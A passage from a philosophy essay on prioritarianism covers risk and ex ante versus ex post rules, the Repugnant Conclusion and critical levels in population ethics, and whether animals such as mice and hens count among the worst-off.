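The second charge holds even if we should be cautious on Anandi's behalf. Two children, Denise and Edmund, will both be at level 60 if their family moves to the city. If it moves to the suburb, there is an even chance that Denise rises to slightly more than 70, and otherwise one child falls to 50. An ex post prioritarian using square roots accepts the suburb once Denise's possible level reaches about 70.9, whether Denise or Edmund might fall. Many people would require a larger gain if Edmund bore the risk. Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite surveys in which people gave the worst-off more weight in trade-offs between people than in trade-offs within one life. Cooper and colleagues found the same.

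Parfit replied that when we choose for an unconscious patient whose preferences we don't know, we should be more cautious than the patient might rationally be. If the patient is awake and prefers the riskier treatment, respect for their autonomy can outweigh the safer treatment's better expected outcome. Greaves objects that this concerns how we ought to act, not which prospect is better. That seems right, so a prioritarian who relies on Parfit's reply has not shown that the riskier treatment is the worse prospect.

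Parfit's other reply is harder to dismiss. Suppose we remove Ted from the earlier example and leave Tom's situation unchanged. We can choose either to help Tom by ten units if he is badly off or to help him by eleven if he is well off. Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree that in the two-person case, Tom could complain if we chose the eleven units and he turned out to be at 10. Parfit asks why the same complaint would fail when Tom is alone. Otsuka and Voorhoeve answer that Tom's claim no longer competes with anyone else's, but he would be just as badly off and would have missed the same benefit.

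He also imagined a world where either everyone will suffer greatly or everyone will be very happy, with equal chances. We could either relieve some of the suffering if it occurs, or increase the happiness by a slightly larger amount if that occurs instead. Nobody could end up better or worse off than anyone else, so there is neither inequality nor conflict, yet many people would choose to relieve the suffering. Voorhoeve answered that this may show only that suffering matters more than happiness, not that badly-off people have priority. Parfit pointed out that someone can suffer without being badly off. A mountaineer in pain on a summit may be better off, all things considered, than someone comfortable at home, and our reason to relieve the pain then seems weaker than it would be if the mountaineer were badly off.

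Others would limit what prioritarianism claims. *In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter 2012) holds that prioritarianism is a response to the separateness of persons, even if it may disregard the unity of the individual. *Priority, Preference and Value* (O'Neill 2012) replies that a benefit's value for a person can differ from its impersonal value, or alternatively that prioritarians can accept the claim about single-person cases without harming their view. Adler and Holtug suggest using the weights only when people's interests conflict, so that Anandi gets the treatment that is best for her in expectation. But then a stranger who would gain a trivial amount from the other treatment could create a conflict, bring back the weights and reverse the decision about Anandi.

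### Averaging first

Under both the ex ante and the equal-equivalent rule, Anandi gets the treatment with the higher average. Otsuka and Voorhoeve test rules of this kind on families who must move before they know whether a child will become disabled. A disabled child would be at level 39 in the city and 30 in the suburb, and a healthy child at 60 in the city and 70 in the suburb. Each child has an even chance of disability. Where there are two children, either exactly one of them will be disabled (opposite fates) or both or neither will (shared fate). With square roots, the rules recommend the following:

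| Rule | One child | Opposite fates | Shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post prioritarianism | City | City | City |
| Ex ante prioritarianism | Suburb | Suburb | Suburb |
| Equal-equivalent rule | Suburb | City | Suburb |

Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the family should choose the city when one child will be disabled and the other healthy, because the disabled child will then have the stronger claim. There are no competing claims if the family has only one child or if both children will share the same fate.

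The equal-equivalent rule fits this pattern but violates separability. If Anandi is the only person we count, the treatment for the slight impairment scores higher, 6 to 5.5. If we add one person at level 100 whom neither treatment can affect, the treatment for the severe impairment scores higher, 37.99 to 37.94. The well-being of Parfit's ancient Egyptians would again affect which present choices are better, and prioritarians would lose one of their main reasons for preferring their view to egalitarianism.

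Parfit proposed a hybrid that gives extra weight both to people who end up badly off and to people who have poor prospects. Suppose there is one cure for two patients, Jack and Jill. Whoever gets it will live to 80, and the other will die at 40. For an ex post prioritarian, tossing a coin is no better than giving the cure to Jack, because the possible outcomes are equally good. Parfit thought we ought to toss the coin, and ex ante weights explain why, since the toss raises Jill's life expectancy from 40 to 60. Otsuka and Voorhoeve consider the hybrid more plausible than either of its parts. But it can still go against Anandi's expected interests, and it treats opposite fates and a shared fate the same, because each child has the same chances in both cases.

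The ex ante rule has a further problem when information arrives before the choice. Suppose the parents of the children with opposite fates will get the diagnosis before they move. Once they know which child is disabled, nothing is uncertain, and using square roots, the city scores 13.99 and the suburb 13.84. They will therefore choose the city whatever the diagnosis, which gives each child an expected 49.5 before the diagnosis is known. Choosing the suburb whatever the diagnosis would give each child an expected 50. By applying the rule at each step, the parents carry out a plan that is worse in expectation for both children, which ex ante Pareto was supposed to prevent. They would even accept a small loss to avoid getting the diagnosis before the move.

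They could instead make the best plan at the start and keep to it. They would then have to choose the suburb after the diagnosis, knowingly giving the healthy child a larger benefit instead of giving the disabled child a smaller one, which hardly gives priority to the worse off. It is also unclear what counts as the start. If each agent plans from their own first choice, two agents can still jointly do what is worse in expectation for everyone. If the start is the beginning of time, many people had some chance of never existing, and it is doubtful that they had an expected level of well-being. The case for the ex ante rule over the ex post rule is therefore much weaker than it first appears.

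### Judging by actual results

Holtug responds by judging choices by their actual results, a position called factualism. On this view, Anandi should have the treatment for whichever impairment she will actually develop. That treatment is both morally best and best for her, so the two never conflict. Ex ante Pareto also loses its appeal on this view, because what ultimately matters for a person is how well off they end up, and average well-being is only a guide to that.

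Anandi's doctor still has to choose without knowing the result. Holtug treats how to choose as a separate question, about which decision procedure would best promote good outcomes. But suppose a third treatment would leave Anandi at 3.9 if the impairment is severe and 9.9 if it is slight. The doctor should plainly give this treatment, even though it is certain that another would turn out better. Any sensible procedure must allow for this by weighting possible results by how likely they are, so factualists still need something like one of the three rules.

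### Dropping the Bernoulli premise

Suppose the value of a gamble to a person already reflects caution, so that its value to Carlie is the average of the square roots of its outcomes. The coin toss between 80 and 20 is then worth 6.71 to her, and a certain 50 is worth 7.07. The same holds for Dave, so the safe option is better for both of them and the conflict with state dominance disappears. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ex post prioritarianism satisfies every principle in the table of rules if the function that describes personal caution is the same as g. Utilitarianism now violates ex ante Pareto, because it counts the gamble and the safe option as equally good.

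The other two prioritarian rules do not improve. Ex ante prioritarianism still violates state dominance, and the equal-equivalent rule no longer satisfies ex ante Pareto even when everyone is certain to be equally well off. If personal caution and g have different shapes, ex post prioritarianism and utilitarianism both violate ex ante Pareto, so utilitarianism has no advantage here.

The two functions would match because, under Harsanyi's theorem, overall value must be a sum of people's utilities. If those utilities rise less and less steeply with well-being, overall value does too. But the extra weight for the worse off then comes entirely from what is prudent for individuals, which is the same difficulty prioritarians face behind the veil of ignorance.

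### Is prioritarianism just utilitarianism on another scale?

Broome doubts that prioritarianism and utilitarianism are distinct views. If we relabel the weighted value g(w) as the person's well-being, any prioritarian sum becomes a plain sum of well-being, and the ranking of outcomes doesn't change.

The usual reply is that the two scales assign different sizes to the same benefits. On the original scale, going from 25 to 100 is three times as large a benefit as going from 0 to 25, but on the square-root scale the two benefits are equal. We should not pick a scale to fit our moral ranking, so if the original scale is right, the square-root scale misdescribes how much people gain.

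This reply requires an independent way to measure benefits. The most precise method available is von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which derives utilities from a ranking of gambles. In *Antiprioritarianism*, Greaves (2015) calls prioritarianism "Technical" if it gives diminishing weight to these utilities and "Primitivist" if it gives diminishing weight to a more basic quantity of well-being. Greaves argues that the two theories are entirely distinct and that the intuition of priority to the worse off gives no support to the Technical one.

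In Greaves's example, Olga gets either a coin toss that gives her a utility of 0 or 9, or a certain 4. The toss is better for her by definition, because its average utility is 4.5. But a Technical prioritarian who uses the square root of utility must call the toss morally worse, because its average square root is 1.5 and that of the certain 4 is 2. A Primitivist can say that Olga's well-being is 0 or 81 with the toss and 16 without it, and that her utilities are the square roots of those levels. The toss is then better both for her and morally. But this Primitivist ranks every prospect as a utilitarian who adds up utilities would, and Greaves agrees with the critics that the difference between them is merely terminological. In *Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* (2017), Greaves argues that the word "well-being" does not determine which of these quantities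 it refers to.

In *The Priority View*, McCarthy notes that Parfit moved from one kind of scale to the other. Parfit's early work measured benefits without mentioning risk, while his later work on risk assumed the Bernoulli premise. McCarthy cites empirical studies in which scales based on the strength of people's preferences did not match those based on their choices between gambles. The same ranking could then be utilitarian on one scale and prioritarian on the other, so McCarthy doubts that anyone can simply intuit how we should distribute units of well-being.

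This problem also arises without risk, because Parfit's numbers for Nagel's two children assume a scale too. It is less serious when the priority is strong. We can roughly judge the size of benefits without thinking about gambles, as we did with Darsh's headaches, but these judgements are probably too rough to distinguish a prioritarian with a very low γ from a utilitarian with a slightly different scale. At γ = 2, however, one person's fall from level 10 to 9 outweighs another's rise from 100 to any higher level. A utilitarian could agree only by claiming that the rise is always the smaller change in well-being, however good the second person's life becomes, which is hard to believe.

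### Agents that make many decisions

A hospital, a government agency or an AI system may apply the same rule to thousands of people. Suppose one of them chooses treatments for 1,000 patients in Anandi's position, whose risks are independent. If it always treats the slight impairment, it is almost certain to leave about 500 people at level 2 and 500 at level 10. If it always treats the severe one, about 500 will be at level 4 and 500 at level 7, which a square-root prioritarian considers better. Ex ante prioritarianism still recommends the first policy, because it gives each patient a higher expected level.

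Under the equal-equivalent rule, the best treatment depends on the number of patients. If nobody else counts, treating the slight impairment is better for up to four patients, and treating the severe impairment is better for five or more. Under the ex post rule, the right treatment for one patient doesn't depend on how many others there are, so an agent can much more easily make decisions one at a time. An ex post agent also never has a reason to turn down free information, unlike the parents who would pay to postpone a diagnosis.

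These are good reasons for a prioritarian agent to use the ex post rule, even though the agent will then sometimes give a patient a treatment that is worse for them on average. If patients can express a preference, the agent can follow it out of respect for their autonomy, as Parfit recommended. Otherwise, the agent's designers must decide whether it should be more cautious for patients than the patients would be for themselves.

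## What happens when the number of people can change?

Apart from Huemer's three worlds, every choice so far has involved the same people in each outcome, but many real choices affect who exists. Prenatal care, foreign aid and education subsidies can all affect how many people are born, and even a policy that doesn't change the number may change who they are. In *Future Generations*, Adler (2009) quotes the philosopher Gregory Kavka, who says he would never have existed if his father had been on duty at an army camp one weekend, because a person grows from one particular egg and sperm. A policy that changes who has children with whom, and when, can eventually lead to an entirely different population.

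To rank such outcomes, we have to compare lists of different lengths, and where we set zero now matters a great deal. From here on, level 0 is a neutral life, which is neither worth living nor worth not living.

### Maximin and the person who is never born

Suppose the worst-off person in a society is at level 60, and a couple could have a child whose life would go well, at level 59, without affecting anyone else. Under maximin, having the child makes the outcome worse, because the minimum falls from 60 to 59. By the same reasoning, an outcome would be better if its worst-off member had never existed. Maximin also ranks a world with one person at level 61 above a world of ten billion people in which one is at 60 and the rest are at 1,000.

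Maximin is also too permissive about adding some lives. If one person is already at −50, it implies that adding a billion people at −49 makes the outcome no worse.

Killing is different from never creating, because someone who dies has still lived and stays on the list. If the child at level 59 is born and somebody kills them halfway through a life of even quality, their lifetime level is about 30, and the minimum falls to that level. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, consider lifetime levels essential for this reason. If we listed only the people alive at a given moment, killing the worst-off would raise the minimum. But even with lifetime levels, maximin counts a killing as a loss only if it lowers the minimum. If the minimum is 60 and somebody kills a person who would have reached level 90, leaving them at level 70, the outcome is no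 worse under maximin, but it is worse under prioritarianism.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

Prioritarians who add up weighted levels will say that adding the child at level 59 makes the outcome better, provided their function g gives a neutral life a value of zero, as the square root does. But they must say the same about adding vast numbers of people whose lives are barely worth living.

Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion" is the claim that, for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Utilitarians who rank outcomes by total well-being must accept this. Ten billion people at level 100 have the same total as 100 trillion people at level 0.01, so on their view more than 100 trillion people at level 0.01 would be better than the ten billion.

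A prioritarian needs far fewer. With square roots, each person at level 100 adds 10 to the score and each person at 0.01 adds 0.1. Slightly more than a trillion people at 0.01 therefore outrank the ten billion, although their total well-being is only about a hundredth as large. At γ = 0.9, about 25 billion people would be enough. Holtug (2007), in *On Giving Priority to Possible Future People*, calls this stronger result the super-repugnant conclusion. It follows because the first units in any life have the most weight, so creating a person with ten units of well-being is better than giving ten units to somebody who already has a life worth living. (The same sum would favour replacing humans with enough artificial minds at 0.01, if such minds can have well-being.)

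Less extreme cases are also uncomfortable. Francis (2022), in *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism*, expects many prioritarians to think it better to raise two people from well-being level 1 to 20 than one person from 20 to 100. If that is better, and adding people with good lives never makes an outcome worse, then thirty billion people at level 20 are no worse than ten billion at 100. The larger population has 40% less total well-being, and everyone in it is much worse off than anyone in the smaller one.

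Changing the function g would not be enough to escape the original Repugnant Conclusion. Blackorby and colleagues prove that a much wider class of rules leads to it, and the proof is easy to follow with numbers:

1. Start with ten billion people at level 100 and add 200 trillion people at 0.005. If adding a life worth living is always an improvement, this is better.
2. Share out the total equally, which leaves everyone just below 0.01. Any rule that is not biased towards inequality counts this as no worse.
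3. Raise everyone to 0.01, which is better for everyone.

Steps 2 and 3 are very hard to reject, so anyone who wants to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion should deny that adding a good life is always an improvement. Blackorby and colleagues deny this, arguing that people who do not exist have no interests and cannot gain by being created. Maximin avoids the conclusion at the same step, but under maximin, adding the child at level 59 is worse for a reason unrelated to the interests of people who do not exist.

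One could also accept the repugnant conclusion. Spears and Budolfson, in *Repugnant conclusions*, complain that long efforts to avoid it have kept population ethics from guiding policy. But someone who accepts the utilitarian version need not accept the prioritarian one, in which the population ranked as better has less total well-being.

### Miserable lives

Prioritarianism does better when lives are bad. The square root has no real value for negative levels, so we can use g(w) = 1 − e^(−w/100). This function gives a small gain at level 25 about twice the weight of the same gain at level 100, much as the square root does.

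A utilitarian thinks a population at −0.01 is worse than ten billion people at −100 once it exceeds 100 trillion people. With this function, a prioritarian thinks so only once it exceeds about 172 trillion. Both views therefore imply what John Broome called the negative repugnant conclusion, that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion terrible ones, but prioritarianism requires more total suffering in the larger population. Holtug adds that prioritarians should find this conclusion more disturbing than the original repugnant conclusion, because on their view the difference between −10 and −1 matters more than the difference between 1 and 10.

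Many people also believe in an asymmetry: creating a miserable person makes the world worse, but creating a happy person does not make it better. Some future children will certainly be miserable, so if the happiness of the others counts for nothing, it would be better, other things being equal, for everyone to stop having children. Prioritarianism implies a weaker asymmetry, in which a bad life counts for more than an equally good one. With the function above, a life at −100 subtracts 1.72 from the score and a life at 100 adds 0.63, so it takes three such happy lives to make up for the miserable one.

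Holtug once thought that utilitarianism was the better view about population but no longer does, partly because of these results. They are advantages, but they do not make the super-repugnant conclusion easier to believe. Holtug also points out that population growth on that scale would push many people below zero and probably lead to conflict. That is a good reason not to attempt it, but the objection is about a world where everyone's life is worth living.

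Using one function for both good and bad lives creates a further difficulty. *Prioritarianism for variable populations* (Brown 2007) argues that the simplest form of prioritarianism is untenable when the population varies, and proposes several revisions. Part of the difficulty is that g must keep getting steeper as levels fall, so how much priority we want to give the worse-off among people with good lives affects how much bad lives count. The table shows this for functions of the form 1 − e^(−kw).

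| Weight of a gain at level 25, compared with level 100 | Lives at 100 needed to make up for one at −100 |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 |
| 4 times | 7 |
| 16 times | 41 |

Perhaps 41 is the right answer, since a life at −100 may be horrific. But it is odd to reach that number by deciding how to share benefits between two people whose lives are both going well, and other functions give different numbers.

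### Averages and critical levels

Average prioritarianism divides the weighted sum by the number of people. With square roots, the ten billion people at level 100 score 10 and any number of people at 0.01 score 0.1, so the Repugnant Conclusion does not follow. But averaging brings back the problem of Parfit's ancient Egyptians, as we saw with Huemer's worlds. Worse, if everyone is at −100, adding a million people at −50 raises the average, so creating a million miserable people counts as an improvement.

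A critical level is the level at which adding a person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the prioritarian version, with critical level l, as

[g(w₁) − g(l)] + [g(w₂) − g(l)] + … + [g(wₙ) − g(l)].

When the population is fixed, we subtract the same amount from every outcome, so the earlier rankings don't change. When it varies, the subtraction determines which lives are worth adding. Without it, the ordinary Atkinson formula at γ = 2 gives every life a negative score, −1/w, so the best world would be an empty one. No constant can bring the score of a neutral life (w = 0) to zero, because −1/w falls without limit as w approaches zero. Prioritarians who use the formula with γ at 1 or above therefore need a critical level greater than zero.

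Suppose g is the square root and l is 25. Each person at level 100 now adds 5, and each person at 0.01 subtracts 4.9, so no number of people at 0.01 can outrank the ten billion at 100. Slightly more than 500 billion people at level 26 still can, but that is easier to accept if life at level 26 is reasonably good.

The drawback is that lives between 0 and 25 count against an outcome even though they are worth living. With the exponential function from the previous section and the same critical level, creating 27 people at level 16 is worse than creating one person at −100. This is very hard to accept. Parfit (2016) discusses an alternative on which lives in this range have neither positive nor negative value. But it would then be no worse if people in this range had lives that were barely worth living rather than almost reasonably good. Parfit suggests calling this the Callous Conclusion.

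Critical levels also don't prevent prioritarians from preferring a smaller total of well-being spread among more people. If we value each person's well-being by its square root and set the critical level at 25, twenty billion people at 196 rank above ten billion at 400, although their total well-being is smaller. Francis proves that the problem arises for every plausible version of the view.

Leximin can use a critical level too. To compare populations of different sizes, we add imaginary people at that level to the shorter list until the lengths match, and then apply leximin. With a critical level of zero, ten billion and one people at 0.01 outrank ten billion at 100, because the shorter list gains an imaginary person at 0. This is the Repugnant Conclusion with a single extra person. Raising the critical level to 25 prevents it. But creating one person at level 24 then makes the outcome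 worse, even if it also raises everybody else from 100 to 1,000.

Stroppa, in *The Monstrous Conclusion*, worries about the opposite extreme, in which one person with enough well-being outranks any population. Total, average and critical-level views all imply this. Under the square-root rule, a single person would have to exceed level 10²² to outrank ten billion people at 100, compared with 10¹² under utilitarianism. Stroppa proposes a function that puts an upper limit on how much one life can contribute. At γ = 2 with a critical level of 1, for example, a life contributes 1 − 1/w, which never reaches 1, so two people at level 100 outrank any one person. Stroppa admits that a limit has a drawback, which we have already seen at γ = 2, where no gain to someone at level 100 could make up for another person's fall from 10 to 9.

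### Restricting priority to the same people

Perhaps prioritarians should not count added lives at all. Adler sets out a case for this based on the person-affecting principle, which Temkin rejected. If a person, Jill, never exists, her non-existence is not worse for her, and it seems to follow that existence is not better for her. We should then ignore her well-being when we compare an outcome in which she exists with one in which she does not. Adler calls this conclusion unpalatable, because it implies that creating Jill would not make the outcome worse even if her life would be nothing but agony.

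A compromise is to apply prioritarian weights to people who exist in both of the outcomes being compared and to count everyone else's well-being without weighting. Holtug shows that this makes "better than" intransitive. The argument works with outcomes like these:

| Outcome | Priya | Quinn | Rosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 9 | never exists |
| B | 49 | 49 | never exists |
| C | 49 | never exists | 49 |

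A square-root prioritarian ranks B above A, by 14 to 13. B and C are equally good, since Priya is at the same level in both and Quinn and Rosa each count for 49. So C should be better than A. But only Priya exists in both A and C. Rosa has 40 units more in C than Quinn has in A, while Priya has 51 fewer in C than in A. A prioritarian who gives Priya's loss at least its ordinary weight must therefore say that A is better than C.

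Parfit once suggested setting aside only cases where the number of people differs between outcomes. He later held that the priority view does not apply to any case where different people would exist in the different outcomes, and that for such cases "we need other principles". If Kavka is right about conception, almost every large decision about energy or economic growth changes who will exist, so under this stricter limit the priority view would apply to few large policy decisions.

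Michael Otsuka and Shlomi Segall both criticise the restriction. Otsuka argues that it has no plausible rationale consistent with Parfit's defence of priority, and that the principles that might justify it lead to a different view, based on people's competing claims. The objection seems right, because if a benefit to Nagel's disabled child matters more because of how badly off that child is, it should not matter less because a different sibling would have been born in the suburb.

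Francis argues that the restriction would not even avoid the problem. If we start with one person at level 100 and add another at level 1, the outcome does not seem worse, because the newcomer has a life worth living and harms nobody. The restricted view does apply to moving the same two people to 49 each, and it favours that change. By transitivity, one person at 100 is not better than two people at 49, even though the two have less in total and the first person has lost more than half. This resembles Huemer's argument but needs a weaker premise, that adding a good life does not make things worse. Egalitarians can reject that premise because the newcomer creates inequality, but prioritarians care only about absolute levels and have no obvious reason to reject it.

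Parfit compared his restriction to the way ethicists treat infinity. He argued that the lack of a good theory of infinite suffering does not undermine theories about finite amounts. Francis replies that the comparison would help only if every rival view had the same problem, but utilitarianism can cover populations of different sizes without ever preferring a smaller total. This objection counts against prioritarianism but does not settle the matter, because utilitarianism still implies the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion.

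Francis also describes a view that keeps some priority but avoids the super-repugnant conclusion. It ranks good lives by their total welfare and gives extra weight only to people whose welfare is below zero. But most of the cases that made priority attractive concern people whose lives are worth living. On this view, Arneson's ice cream would go to Felicity, who is rich and happy, because she would enjoy it more than Dolores would.

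## Do animals count among the worst-off?

Every list of well-being levels so far has included only people. But a mouse's life can also go well or badly for the mouse, and if prioritarians add mice to the list, they will be near the bottom. Mice live for a year or two and lack many of the things that make human lives go well, such as deep relationships and knowledge of the world. Giving priority to the worse off then seems to require moving resources from people to mice.

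The philosopher Peter Vallentyne called this the "problematic conclusion". The argument has four steps:

1. A benefit to an animal matters as much as an equal benefit to a person who is equally well off.
2. Most animals have much lower lifetime well-being than most people.
3. A benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.
4. A benefit to most animals therefore matters more than an equal benefit to most people.

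Vallentyne was writing about egalitarians, who must count the gap between people and mice as an inequality. Prioritarians face the same problem because they accept step 3. An egalitarian might reply that inequality matters only within a society, and that mice don't belong to ours. That reply doesn't help prioritarians, who give a mouse at level 1 the same priority whether or not any people exist. With square roots, a small benefit to that mouse has ten times the weight of the same benefit to a person at level 100. At γ = 2 it has 10,000 times the weight, and under leximin the mouse's gain comes first however small it is.

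### Leaving animals off the list

Adler excludes animals from the prioritarian sum, arguing that we can harm an animal but "cannot act unfairly toward an animal", because animals cannot deliberate about norms (quoted in Morreale 2021, *Distributive Justice and Animal Welfare*). Morreale objects that prioritarians of this kind hold that well-being is what ultimately has value, and animals have well-being too. The objection seems right, since newborn babies cannot deliberate about norms either and no prioritarian would exclude them.

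Rawls could exclude animals more easily, because the difference principle is about how the members of a society share what they produce together. Even that is open to dispute, since farm animals bear some of the heaviest burdens of human society, as Catia Faria points out in defending priority for animals. Someone who uses maximin to rank whole outcomes cannot appeal to shared production to exclude animals.

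Morreale suggests basing priority on compassion, which people feel more strongly for those who are worse off and, Morreale assumes, for their own species. Gains to animals would then have less value. But many people also feel more compassion for their compatriots than for foreigners, and that is no reason to think a foreigner's suffering is less bad.

### Comparing animals with what they could attain

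Vallentyne considered replacing well-being with "fortune", the share of its possible well-being that a creature actually has. Suppose a mouse has a well-being of 1 out of a possible 2, and a human has 100 out of a possible 200. Both have a fortune of one half, so an egalitarian about fortune has no reason to transfer anything between them.

If a prioritarian applies g to fortune and adds up the results, a unit of well-being counts a hundred times as much for the mouse as for the human, because it raises the mouse's fortune by a half and the human's by only 1/200. The prioritarian could instead use fortune only to set the weight and measure the gain in ordinary well-being, so that a unit counts equally for both.

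The problem case is a human whose cognitive disability is so severe that they could never be better off than a mouse. If we compare this person's level with their own maximum, someone at level 1 out of 2 is as fortunate as a typical human and gets no priority, although hardly any human is worse off. In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you're an egalitarian, how come you're a speciesist?*, Faria finds this unacceptable and argues that such a person's interests are, if anything, more pressing. If we use the normal human maximum instead, the person's fortune is 1/200 and they get strong priority, but a mouse with the same abilities and level gets none. Vallentyne saw this difficulty and asked why morality should be more concerned with the human than with the mouse.

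### Giving animals a lower moral status

Shelly Kagan rejects step 1 in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019). Kagan argues that we would be appalled if huge numbers of people were as badly off as mice while a few lived as we do. If mice have the same moral status as people, we should be just as appalled by the world as it is, and should perhaps leave expensive cheeses out for them. Kagan finds this absurd but thinks we should still care about distribution, and so concludes that people have a higher moral status than mice and that a creature's status affects how strong its claims are.

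One of Kagan's formulas multiplies a creature's well-being by its status. A prioritarian has to apply this multiplier after g, because applying it first would make a low-status creature appear even worse off. At γ = 2, giving a mouse a status of 0.01 before applying g would make its claim to another unit of well-being a hundred times stronger. When the multiplier is applied after g, cancelling the mouse's priority over a person at level 100 requires a status of 1/10 if g is the square root and 1/10,000 at γ = 2. Weighting by fortune gives the same ratios in Vallentyne's example, so the two replies are nearly equivalent for an Atkinson prioritarian.

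Giving a mouse a status of 1/10,000 also has a drawback. Relieving a person's pain then counts 10,000 times as much as relieving the same pain in a mouse, even when both are at level 1 and so equally well off.

Kagan thinks human pain matters more than animal pain, and supports this with a case in which a human and a mouse have equally painful toothaches. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, replies that the human has more at stake, because a toothache also keeps a person from friends and work. Lloyd instead imagines a human and a dog who each stub a toe. The pain fades quickly and both immediately forget it, and Lloyd sees no reason to prefer helping the human.

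Severe cognitive disability is a problem for Kagan too, if status depends on mental capacities. Kagan answers that the capacities a creature could have had also raise its status. Someone with brain damage could have had the capacity to reason, whereas a mouse could have had it only in a world very unlike ours. Lloyd objects that it is hard to see why capacities someone lacks and will never have should matter so much.

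Jeff Sebo, reviewing *How to Count Animals, more or less*, doubts the intuitions behind the argument. People tend to underestimate what animals can feel and do, and they have an interest in giving animals a low status, because a higher status would require people to change much of how they live. Kagan could adjust for this bias by rounding animals' status up, but Sebo points out that our sense of how far to round up would also be biased.

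In *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, Crummett (2021) adds cases that a difference in status cannot explain. In fantasy stories, elves have minds like ours and live for centuries, yet readers do not think elves should make large sacrifices to compensate humans for having shorter lives. Greenland sharks live for perhaps 300 to 500 years. Even if their minds are no more complex than those of mice, few people would want a zookeeper to improve the mouse enclosure instead of the shark tank just because mice die so young.

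Crummett thinks people discount inequalities that arise naturally. If they are right to, Kagan does not need a difference in status to explain why the gap between people and mice does not trouble us. If they are wrong, our lack of concern about that gap is poor evidence for a difference in status. Prioritarians have to say that people are wrong, because on their view the cause of someone's low well-being does not affect how much priority they get. Nagel's disabled child may be badly off from natural causes alone, and we still think the child's treatment is urgent.

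### How much can we benefit animals?

Step 4 compares equal benefits, but the benefits we can provide are seldom equal. Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, argue that equal status would not be as demanding as Kagan claims. By Crummett's account of their reasoning, the capacities that make people better off than animals also allow people to gain more. In Vallentyne's example, the most we could do for the mouse is raise it from 1 to 2. If we take the square root of each level of well-being, raising the person from 100 to 109 is slightly better. Crummett adds that people can probably also suffer more than animals, so the worst-off individuals may well be human.

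This reply works only if the priority given to the worse-off is weak. At γ = 2, no gain to the person at 100, however large, can match raising the mouse from 1 to 2. Cost also matters. O'Brien argues in *Totalism, Animals and the Repugnant Conclusion* that species differ in how efficiently they turn resources into welfare, so the money that brings one person a large benefit might bring a great many animals a small one each.

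We need to know an animal's welfare range, the distance between the worst and the best well-being its kind can have, to know how much it can gain or lose. The research organisation Rethink Priorities has estimated this range for several farmed species. It assumed that well-being consists of pleasure and pain, looked for behavioural and physiological traits that might indicate how intensely an animal can feel, and used several models to estimate a range relative to the human one from those traits. Rethink Priorities' *How to measure capacity for welfare and moral status* describes the task as "tremendously difficult".

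Tatjana Višak argues that different species probably have the same capacity for pleasure. A review of Višak's *Capacity for Welfare Across Species* suggests the objection that animals differ greatly in their nervous systems and that sensitivity to pain varies even among humans. Višak also argues that if animals' well-being were much lower than ours, prioritarians would have to direct resources to them, so any theory of welfare that predicts a large difference must be false. Rethink Priorities' *Don't Balk at Animal-Friendly Results* considers a similar argument for rejecting the finding that chickens and humans can have roughly equal welfare at any given time, which is that utilitarians would then have to spend far more on animals. It replies that any fault lies with utilitarianism. Likewise, if prioritarianism has absurd results for mice, that seems to be a reason to doubt prioritarianism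 rather than the claim that mice have much lower well-being than we do.

These estimates concern well-being at a moment, and an animal whose range at a moment matches ours can still have a much smaller range over its lifetime. Whether prioritarians weight moments or lifetimes can reverse their ranking of two outcomes. Morreale describes a human who lives for four periods and a dog who lives for one. In outcome X, both are at level 10 in every period of their lives. In Y, the human is at 6.25 in every period and the dog is at 25. Each outcome contains 50 units in total. Prioritarians who weight lifetimes prefer Y, because it gives both a lifetime level of 25, while those who weight moments prefer X, where every moment is equally good. (Morreale gives the opposite verdict for moments, apparently by mistake.) Holtug notes that weighting moments is awkward when someone is badly off now but better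 off the rest of the time.

An invented example combines both questions. A person lives for 80 years and a hen for 8, each always halfway between a neutral state and the best their kind can feel. We can make one of them slightly happier for a day, and the increase would be the same share of that range for either one. The table gives the value of helping the hen, with the value of helping the person set to 1.

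| Hen's range compared with a human's | Utilitarian | Square root, momentary | Square root, lifetime | γ = 2, momentary | γ = 2, lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 1 | **3.2** | 1 | **100** |
| A quarter | 0.25 | 0.5 | **1.6** | **4** | **400** |
| A hundredth | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.32 | **100** | **10,000** |

We should help the hen when the figure is above 1. With square roots and a range of a quarter, the hen comes first only if we weight lifetimes rather than moments. With a range of a hundredth, the person comes first either way.

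At γ = 2, the hen's claim gets stronger as its range shrinks. If the range is a hundred times smaller, the benefit is a hundred times smaller, but the hen's level is also a hundred times lower, which multiplies the weight by 10,000. The claim is then a hundred times stronger, whereas at γ = 1 the two effects cancel. It is very hard to believe that we have more reason to help hens if we discover that they feel less.

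The problem comes from the Atkinson formula, which gives gains unlimited weight as levels approach zero. Under the function 1 − e^(−w/100), a small gain at level 0 counts only about 2.7 times as much as the same gain at level 100, so a creature with a life worth living never gets more than that advantage over a person at 100. Prioritarians who want to count animals should use a function like this, which avoids much of the problematic conclusion. They still have to give extra weight to animals whose lives are bad, but a creature with a small range can't fall far below zero.

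### Can many small benefits outweigh a human life?

Some animals may have welfare ranges less than a thousandth of ours. Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, asks whether any number of benefits to such animals could outweigh saving one human life. It is natural to say no. Most people would save a life rather than cure any number of mild headaches, presumably because curing a headache is a tiny benefit compared with saving a life. The greatest benefit a bee can receive may be just as tiny.

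Lohmar tests this principle by imagining a species whose range exceeds ours as much as ours exceeds a bee's. Suppose we could either give one member of this species a benefit a million times larger than the largest a human can have, or use the same resources to give a billion people that largest human benefit. Helping the people would do a thousand times as much good in total (unlike in Nozick's utility monster case, where the monster gains more than everyone else combined). But if tiny benefits can never outweigh a comparatively huge one, we must help the single creature, no matter how many people we could help instead. That is clearly wrong, so Lohmar infers that the principle is false.

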